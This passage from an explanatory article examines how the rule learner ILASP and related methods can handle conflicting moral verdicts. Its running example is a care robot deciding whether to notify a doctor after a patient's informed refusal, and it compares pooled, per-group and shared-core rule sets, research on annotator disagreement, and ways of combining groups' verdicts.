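The second line adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 for failing to notify about serious harm, and the third adds a penalty of 1 at level 1 for overriding an informed refusal. For group 2, the designers would swap the levels. If both constraints had the same level, the two answer sets would tie. This encoding is closer to Ross's theory than H2 is, because both duties stay in the program and the overridden one still adds a penalty.

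ILASP can learn weak constraints from examples that compare answer sets. But the two groups' comparisons would conflict just as their verdicts do, so ILASP would still have to leave some uncovered.

### Leaving a verdict undecided

The designers may decide that the robot's program should record informed refusals as undecided. In ILASP, the obvious tool is the choice rule, which the running example has so far excluded because it covers both sides of a dispute without a penalty. With no conditions, it goes further still:

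`0 { notify } 1.`

This rule covers all 27 judgments, including those everyone agrees on. Its score is just its length, which is lower than the score of any hypothesis that distinguishes the cases. The robot would be free to ignore serious harm or to call a doctor for no reason.

Negative examples close the loophole, as before, but here the designers use them only for the agreed cases. The two formats below stand for a "notify" verdict on plain serious harm and a "do not notify" verdict on no harm:

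`#neg(a1@2, {}, {notify}, {serious_harm.}).`

`#neg(b1@2, {notify}, {}, {}).`

The first is not covered if any answer set omits `notify`, and the second is not covered if any answer set contains it. The seven disputed verdicts remain positive examples. The table shows the scores at a penalty of 2, assuming that the choice in braces adds 2 to a rule's length.

| Hypothesis | Length | Uncovered judgments | Score |
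|---|---|---|---|
| `0 { notify } 1.` | 2 | 20 | 42 |
| H1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| H2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| H2 and `0 { notify } 1 :- informed_refusal.` | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The last hypothesis has the best score of the four. The robot must notify a doctor about plain serious harm, must not do so when there is none, and may do either after an informed refusal.

Oddly, whether this method treats a question as open depends only on the size of the minority. The vote margin determines whether H2 beats H1, but the choice rule beats H2 whenever the penalties it saves on the minority's verdicts exceed the 3 it adds to the length. At a penalty of 2 per verdict, two "notify" verdicts are enough to make the case undecided, even if 300 judges said "do not notify" and the two had clicked the wrong button. To avoid this, the designers could choose which cases ILASP may leave open by setting a threshold in advance and entering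 the majority's verdicts as negative examples whenever the vote is more lopsided than that.

It is also unclear what a learned choice rule means. It could mean that both actions are permissible, that nobody knows which is right, or that the judges disagree. A robot could reasonably act at random in the first case, but perhaps not in the other two. If the designers want the program to make the distinction, they could add "undecided" to the judges' form and let ILASP learn an ordinary rule for it:

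`undecided :- serious_harm, informed_refusal.`

This would record the views of judges who are themselves undecided, but not those of seven people who have all made up their minds. Default-rule learners such as *FOLD-R++* have little alternative to a label of this kind because they learn stratified programs, in which no conclusion depends on its own negation. Such programs have exactly one answer set.

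### Precedents that conflict

Courts face a similar problem, since earlier decisions bind later judges and sometimes contradict each other. In Horty's model of precedent, a court ranks the reason for its decision above the reasons for the losing side. A later court may rule either way as long as its own ranking is consistent with the earlier ones. Group 1's verdicts place serious harm above an informed refusal, and group 2's do the reverse. If the designers treated all seven verdicts as precedents, no further decision could make the set consistent.

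Ilaria Canavotto (2022) studies what precedents can still require when they are inconsistent. One possible standard allows any decision that does not create a new conflict. Another takes the largest consistent sets of precedents and treats a verdict as required only if every set requires it. Both standards permit either verdict on an ordinary informed refusal, because precedents already support each one.

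The two standards give different results when a patient has made an informed refusal and the treatment would also be very painful. Group 2's precedents require the robot not to notify, because the pain strengthens the case for respecting the refusal. Group 1's precedents allow either verdict, since nobody in that group has ranked serious harm above a refusal and pain together. Under the first standard, the robot must not notify, because "notify" would create a new conflict with group 2's precedents and "do not notify" would create none. Under the second standard, the question is still open, because only one of the two consistent sets requires a verdict.

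Neither standard counts votes, so one contrary decision among 400 can leave a question open. This makes them even more sensitive than a choice rule in ILASP. That sensitivity makes some sense for courts, where each decision comes from a judge with authority who has given reasons. It suits the robot's judges less well, because they only filled in a form and some may have misread it.

### Does disagreement show that a rule has an exception?

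Careful judges can split over informed refusals even if the rule about serious harm has no exception there. All seven judges may agree that serious harm is a reason to call a doctor and that an informed refusal is a reason not to, and split only because they disagree about which reason is stronger. A learner that chose H2 would then leave group 1's verdicts uncovered, as if those judges had overlooked the exception.

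The designers could test this with a milder harm. Suppose everyone would notify a doctor about moderate harm if the patient had not refused. The table shows what, under each of three views, a judge should say about an informed refusal.

| The judge's view of an informed refusal | Moderate harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| It does not count | Notify | Notify |
| It counts, but serious harm outranks it | Do not notify | Notify |
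| It outranks serious harm | Do not notify | Do not notify |

Group 1 could hold either of the first two views, and the existing 27 judgments cannot distinguish between these views because none involves moderate harm. If the second view is right, the two groups share a default and an exception but differ on when the exception applies.

An exception can also exist without disagreement. If all seven judges had said "do not notify", ILASP would have learned H2 and covered every judgment, and informed refusals would clearly have been an exception.

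A single judge's verdicts are better evidence of whether a rule is defeasible than disagreement between groups. If a member of group 2 would notify a doctor about serious harm but not after an informed refusal, and she stands by both verdicts, then the rule is defeasible for her, whatever group 1 thinks. A member of group 1 who says "notify" both times may hold a strict rule, or she may hold a defeasible one and not have met a case she would count as an exception.

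## Separate rule sets for different judges or groups

If groups 1 and 2 really follow different rules about informed refusals, the robot's designers can learn a separate rule set for each. A judgment then doesn't count as an error just because someone in the other group disagrees with it. The designers still have to decide whose judgments to pool when learning each rule set, and what the robot should do when the rule sets give different answers.

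### One learning task per judge

The simplest design is to run a separate ILASP learning task for each judge. Each task uses only one judge's judgments, so its data can contain her own inconsistencies but not disagreements between judges.

Law and colleagues used ILASP3 to learn a separate ranked list of weak constraints for each person's taste in cars. Sixty people each compared all 45 pairs from a set of ten cars. The data described each car by its body type, transmission, engine size and whether it was a hybrid. One list put hybrids first, then automatic sedans, then small engines, and finally sedans over SUVs.

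When a tenth of each person's comparisons were held back for testing, ILASP3 predicted 88.0% of those correctly. On the same data, earlier researchers had scored 83.2% with a support vector machine (a standard statistical classifier), 74.7% with decision trees and 72.9% with the rule learner Aleph. Law and colleagues point out that this test is too easy, because if somebody prefers car A to B and B to C, their preference between A and C follows from the other two. They therefore ran a harder test that held back every comparison involving one of the cars, and ILASP3 still got 86.3% right.

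Some people's preferences were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of weak constraints can reproduce a cycle, so ILASP3 had to leave part of it uncovered.

In the sushi experiment, 60 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi, which again gives 45 comparisons per person. ILASP3 predicted 84% of the held-back comparisons, against 81% for decision trees, 78% for Aleph and 76% for the support vector machine, but only on the easier kind of test. A ranking cannot contain circular preferences, yet ILASP3 did slightly worse here than with cars. Law and colleagues suggest that even consistent answers may not fit any permitted hypothesis, for example because the data may lack a feature of the sushi that matters to the person.

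ILASP can learn a fairly accurate account of one person's preferences from a few dozen comparisons. The experiments don't show that separate learning beats joint learning, because Law and colleagues never trained ILASP3 on everybody's answers at once. The experiments also concern taste in cars, where sixty people can each make a different choice, whereas the robot has to choose one action for a patient who may not be among the judges.

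Moral judges may also give far fewer than 45 answers. Suppose each of the robot's seven judges had judged only one case of each kind. For a member of group 2, H2 covers all three judgments and scores 3. The empty hypothesis misses only her "notify" verdict on plain serious harm, so at penalty 2 it scores 2. ILASP would choose the empty hypothesis because its score is lower, which implies that she never wants a doctor called. A second "notify" verdict on plain serious harm would prevent this error by raising the empty hypothesis's score to 4, above H2's 3.

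### One task per group, or a shared core

The designers could instead run a separate task for each group, if they know which group each judge belongs to. Group 1's 13 judgments yield `notify :- serious_harm.` with a score of 2, and group 2's 14 judgments yield H2 with a score of 3. Each rule set covers all of its group's judgments, and the tie at penalty 1 that occurred when ILASP learned from everyone's judgments together disappears.

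The drawback of separate rule sets is that ILASP has to learn each shared rule twice, each time from only part of the evidence. Suppose both groups accept a rule of length 3, and one judgment in each group supports it. With a penalty of 2 per judgment, leaving the rule out adds 2 to each group's score and including it adds 3, so neither group's program will contain it. In a joint task, leaving it out would add 4 and including it would still add only 3, so ILASP would learn it.

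A shared core avoids this. The designers run a single task but add the judge's group to the context of each example:

`#pos(j21@2, {notify}, {}, {serious_harm. informed_refusal. group1.}).`

Rules that don't mention the group apply to everybody, and ILASP can add rules that apply to only one group. Xu and Jurgens call the statistical version of this idea partial pooling. They find it the most common and most successful approach among models of disagreement, partly because it works better when each person has labelled only a few items.

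With the group in the record, the number of permitted rules rises from 9 to 27, and the seven disputed judgments no longer have identical contexts. A third hypothesis, H3, now covers all 27 judgments:

`notify :- serious_harm, not informed_refusal.`

`notify :- serious_harm, group1.`

The first line is the shared core, and the second makes group 1 notify about serious harm even after an informed refusal.

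| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Uncovered judgments | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Score with penalty 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Score with penalty 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

All three tie at penalty 1, and H3 clearly wins at penalty 2. H3 is 3 longer than H2, so it beats H2 whenever the penalties on group 1's contrary verdicts add up to more than 3. As with the choice rule for undecided cases, the result depends only on the size of the minority, not on the vote margin.

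Replacing the second line of H3 with `notify :- informed_refusal, group1.` gives a hypothesis of the same length that covers the same judgments, because nobody has judged an informed refusal of a harmless medicine. This alternative implies that group 1 would want a doctor called when a patient knowingly declines a vitamin pill. At penalty 2, one "do not notify" verdict from group 1 on such a case would rule out the alternative.

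### Are the dissenters mistaken or different?

Under H1, an informed refusal makes no difference, so the four people in group 2 were wrong about their cases. Under H2, it always makes a difference, so the three people in group 1 were wrong. Under H3, all seven applied their own group's rule correctly. H3 does not settle which group's rule is morally better, because it only describes what each group thinks.

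The designers can test these descriptions by asking new judges from both groups about informed refusals. H1 predicts that most people in both groups will say "notify", and H2 predicts that most will say "do not notify". H3 predicts that new members will vote like the old members of their own group. A penalty of 2 implies that judges err one time in five. At that rate, if three new judges from each group all vote with their group, the result is 64 times as likely under H3 as under H1 or H2. At a penalty of 1, one new verdict from each group that matches its old members' verdicts would break the tie, with scores of 7 for H1 and H2 and 6 for H3.

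However, judgments from new members of each group would not show why the groups differ. If the groups used different forms and group 1's form was misleading, it would mislead that group's new members too. The designers should therefore give both groups the same form or assign the forms at random.

They should also ask about another conflict between safety and choice, for example a resident who understands the danger but insists on walking to the shop across an icy road. If the groups split the same way, a difference in outlook becomes much more plausible. If they agree, group 1's rule probably concerns something narrower, such as medicine, or its verdicts on refusals were mistakes.

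### Groups inferred from the judgments

Sometimes the designers have to infer the groups. They could start with a guess, run ILASP on each group, and move each judge to the group whose rules leave the fewest of her judgments uncovered. They would repeat the last two steps until nobody moves. The combined score of the rule sets never rises, so the procedure ends as long as judges stay in their current group when there is a tie. The result can depend on the initial guess. With seven judges there are only 63 ways to form two groups, so the designers could try them all.

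If each of the seven judges had judged one case of each kind, a single rule set would score 9 at penalty 2. Dividing the judges into groups 1 and 2 would lower the total to 5. A third group would add length without covering anything new, so the score puts some limit on the number of groups.

This limit is weak. If only two of the seven judges had said "notify" about an informed refusal, one rule set would score 7 and two would score 5. The two dissenters would then count as a moral group even if both had clicked the wrong button. The method is also circular, because it sorts judges by their verdicts and then uses the groups to explain those verdicts. To check for this, the designers could sort the judges using half of the contested cases and test whether the groups predict the verdicts on the other half. The robot's data don't allow this check because informed refusals are the only kind of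 case that is contested.

Another option is to form the groups from separate evidence. Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, gave 57 students, activists and AI researchers a questionnaire about how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity matter to them morally. A clustering algorithm divided them into groups of 41 and 16, and the smaller group cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. The participants also rated how unacceptable they found YouTube comments about six celebrities involved in controversies.

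Both groups' ratings averaged 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the groups differed on particular celebrities. The smaller group was harsher on comments about Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient on comments about the singer Lizzo (2.59 against 2.72). The differences and the groups are small, but they show how opposite disagreements can cancel out in an overall average. Lo and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's moral scores and their gender, age or role, so sorting the participants by those traits would not have produced the same groups.

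### Does knowing the judge help to predict the verdict?

Separate rule sets make sense only if judges differ in ways that carry over to new cases. Most of the evidence on this comes from statistical models, which can show that one person's labels differ predictably from another's but do not learn logical rules.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators. For each of the same five moral concerns, an annotator marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the opposing vice or neither. Ren and colleagues started with BERT, a language model, and added a layer with separate weights for each annotator. They measured performance by macro F1, a score out of 100 that combines false alarms and misses and counts rare and common labels equally.

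| Model | What it learns about each annotator | Macro F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | Nothing | 62.6 |
| BERT with a bias for each annotator | How readily she uses each label | 66.8 |
| BERT with a full layer for each annotator | How she responds to a tweet's content | 72.8 |

The bias version may have little to do with moral outlook. When Ren and colleagues replaced its learned biases with a count of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. The full layer's extra six points are better evidence that people read the same content differently. But the annotators labelled different sets of tweets, and some pairs had none in common, so part of the gain may reflect which tweets each person saw. The gain over plain BERT was about 17 points for purity and 5 for fairness. Annotators had agreed less on purity, so this is what one would expect if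 the layer was picking up real disagreement.

Labelling the moral content of a tweet differs from judging whether an act was wrong. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the second task because it uses 210,000 verdicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It tests five ways of representing each of the 13,000 judges, such as an identity number or an average of the judge's past comments.

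When other people's verdicts on the same dispute were in the training data, the models were mostly about 85% accurate. On new disputes, accuracy fell to between 66.5% and 69.6%, below the 71% that a program would have scored by always giving the more common verdict, though the models beat that program on macro F1. Accuracy evidently depended more on whether the dispute was in the training data than on information about the judge. A model that used only identity numbers still scored 84.3% for judges who were not in the training data, even though those judges' numbers gave it no useful information.

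Plepi and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps more when the people in a dispute are close, because their models did better on family conflicts than on conflicts between strangers or colleagues. But they compared these results with a fixed baseline of 50 rather than with a model that ignored the judge, so family conflicts may simply be easier to predict.

Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, used the same forum to test what information about a judge is most useful for predicting her verdicts. Their model correctly predicted 67.0% of verdicts on new disputes with no information about the judge, 67.4% with up to five comments in which she mentioned her age, gender or identity, and 71.4% with the five of her past comments most similar to the new dispute. Even the best result is about as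 good as always predicting that the person asking was not in the wrong, which was the verdict in about 70% of cases. The gain is clearer in macro F1, which was 56.0 with no comments, 58.6 with the demographic ones and 62.6 with the similar ones.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found a larger and clearer advantage for personal history over demographic traits. They trained a language model to predict how 2,614 people would rate texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. None of the tasks asked for a moral verdict. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions slightly, and adding a number identifying the person improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone.

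Neither kind of information helped for people who were not in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the small benefit of demographic traits came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique. The model was using the traits to identify individuals and had learned little about how groups such as older women tend to rate texts.

These findings favour grouping the robot's judges by how they judge similar cases rather than by age or gender. The benefit will probably be modest, because even a judge's own history only slightly improved predictions on new disputes.

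### Objections to separate rule sets

Rule learners need less data than neural networks when the permitted rules are few, as the car experiment shows, and a shared core lets the groups pool their evidence on everything they agree about. This helps answer the objection that there will never be enough data for separate rule sets, since the robot's designers have 27 judgments in total, while Ren and colleagues had about 5,600 labels per annotator. More data for each judge may also not help much. Plepi and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.2, between the amount of training data for a judge and the accuracy of predictions about her.

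Overfitting is harder to avoid. If every judge can have her own rules, the designers can explain any verdict by saying that it is just how she sees things. Suppose they add each judge's identity to the record. ILASP could then extend H2 with a rule such as:

`notify :- serious_harm, judge3.`

This rule adds 3 to the length, so at penalty 2 it is worth including once judge 3 has given two contrary verdicts. At penalty 4, one contrary verdict is enough, even if it was a slip. The length of a rule therefore gives some protection against learning rules from slips, but only if the designers keep the penalties low enough to reflect how often people err. They can also require a minimum number of judges before a group gets its own rules, and then test those rules on cases that ILASP has not used, since a rule that came from a slip is unlikely to predict the judge's next verdict.

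Group rule sets also risk stereotyping people. If the designers learned one rule set for young people and another for old people, the robot might treat every old patient as if she held the average old judge's views. Xu and Jurgens describe this as an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of her group. They add that a model meant to represent a minority can repeat stereotypes if it has little data from that minority. Results from Orlikowski and colleagues support this objection.

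Fleisig and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree. The designers could therefore recruit judges of different ages and cultures, but group them by their judgments.

The most serious worry is that separate rule sets can preserve views that a robot should not act on. A group of judges might think that a doctor need not be called for patients who don't speak the local language. With enough such verdicts, ILASP would learn that rule, just as it would learn a rule from a misread form. Fleisig and colleagues similarly warn that personalised systems could support misinformation that a user already believes. They want designers to state openly which disagreements are acceptable, because otherwise the method of combining votes hides those limits and nobody can contest them.

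Separate rule sets make it easier to limit which moral views a robot may act on. A discriminatory rule is written out under the name of the group that holds it, whereas in pooled data the same verdicts might decide a close vote without anyone noticing. The designers can keep the rule as a record of what the group thinks but bar the robot from acting on it. However, someone has to decide which views to exclude, and the people who hold them may object that the designers are imposing their own morality.

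### Choosing one action from several rule sets

Somebody must decide which group's rules apply to a new patient before the robot uses H3, because the fact `group1` describes a judge and a new patient's record has no judge in it. If the designers overlook this, the robot cannot derive `group1` and treats it as false under negation as failure. The second rule then never applies, so an informed refusal always stands.

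Had they marked group 2's records with `group2` instead, ILASP could have learned this second rule:

`notify :- serious_harm, not group2.`

The program would fit the 27 judgments equally well, but the robot would call a doctor about every informed refusal. How it treated patients would depend on which of the two groups the designers happened to name in the records.

It is safer to keep the groups' conclusions apart and write the final decision as a separate step:

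`notify1 :- serious_harm.`

`notify2 :- serious_harm, not informed_refusal.`

`notify1` means that group 1's rules call for notifying a doctor, and `notify2` means that group 2's rules do. The two groups agree when there is no serious harm and when there is serious harm without an informed refusal, so every reasonable method of combining their rules gives the same answer in those cases. They disagree about informed refusals, so the answer there depends on the method.

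| Method | Result for an informed refusal |
|---|---|
| One vote per rule set | Tie, 1 to 1 |
| One vote per judge | Do not notify, 4 to 3 |
| Either group can veto notifying | Do not notify |
| Either group can veto not notifying | Notify |
| An authority adopts group 1's rules | Notify |
| An authority adopts group 2's rules | Do not notify |
| The robot abstains when the rule sets differ | No decision |

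With one vote per judge, the robot acts as it would under H2, so group 1 gains nothing in practice from having its own rules. The vote also depends on which judges the designers recruited. If they weighted each rule set by its support among the home's residents, and 60% sided with group 1, the robot would notify. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of methods from "democratic" ones, which count everybody equally, to "expert-driven" ones, which count only some people. They think more democratic methods suit community norms and more expert-driven methods suit medical questions. An informed refusal involves both, so the groups may also disagree about the method.

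Rule sets can also produce votes on cases that their judges have never considered. ILASP would learn H1 for a third group that had judged only the two easy kinds of case, as it did when the designers deleted the seven disputed judgments. With one vote per rule set, the vote after an informed refusal would then be two to one for notifying, although nobody in the third group has judged such a case. Ren and colleagues met a similar problem when they averaged the predictions of all 23 annotator models to get one label per tweet. The version that predicted individuals best was clearly worse at predicting the aggregated label than BERT trained directly on such labels. They attribute this to models predicting for annotators who had never seen tweets of that kind. The robot's designers could let a group vote only on the kinds of case its members have judged.

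A veto protects minorities, but the designers have to say which action it blocks. The following line lets either group block a call to the doctor:

`notify :- notify1, notify2.`

These two lines let either group insist on one:

`notify :- notify1.`

`notify :- notify2.`

If each group could veto both actions, the robot would have no permitted action after an informed refusal. Vetoes also work badly when there are many rule sets. If 20 judges each had their own rules, and each rule set independently made a wrong objection in 5% of cases, at least one would wrongly object in 64% of cases.

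A designated authority could be the law, the home's ethics committee or the patient herself. The program needs only `notify :- notify2.` if the authority adopts group 2's rules. Letting each patient choose a rule set in advance, while she is well, favors group 2, which believes that the patient's own choice is decisive, over group 1, which denies it. An ethics committee would have to give reasons, though it could be as divided as the judges.

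For abstention, the designers would keep the line that requires both groups to agree and add two more:

`defer :- notify1, not notify2.`

`defer :- notify2, not notify1.`

This improves on a handwritten list of contested cases, because the robot can compare the rule sets on any record, including combinations of facts that nobody has judged. Their agreement can still be misleading. Both rule sets would leave the doctor out when a patient knowingly refuses a harmless medicine, though no judge in either group has considered that case. When the rule sets disagree, whatever the robot does until the disagreement is settled still favors one group.

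Both groups may be able to accept a third action. Fleisig and colleagues point out that preferences that seem to conflict are sometimes compatible once a system has more options. The robot could offer the patient a talk with a nurse and tell nobody if she declines. Group 2 would probably approve, and group 1 may or may not think the offer is enough. The judges' form allowed only "notify" and "do not notify", so the designers would have to add the new option and ask both groups again.
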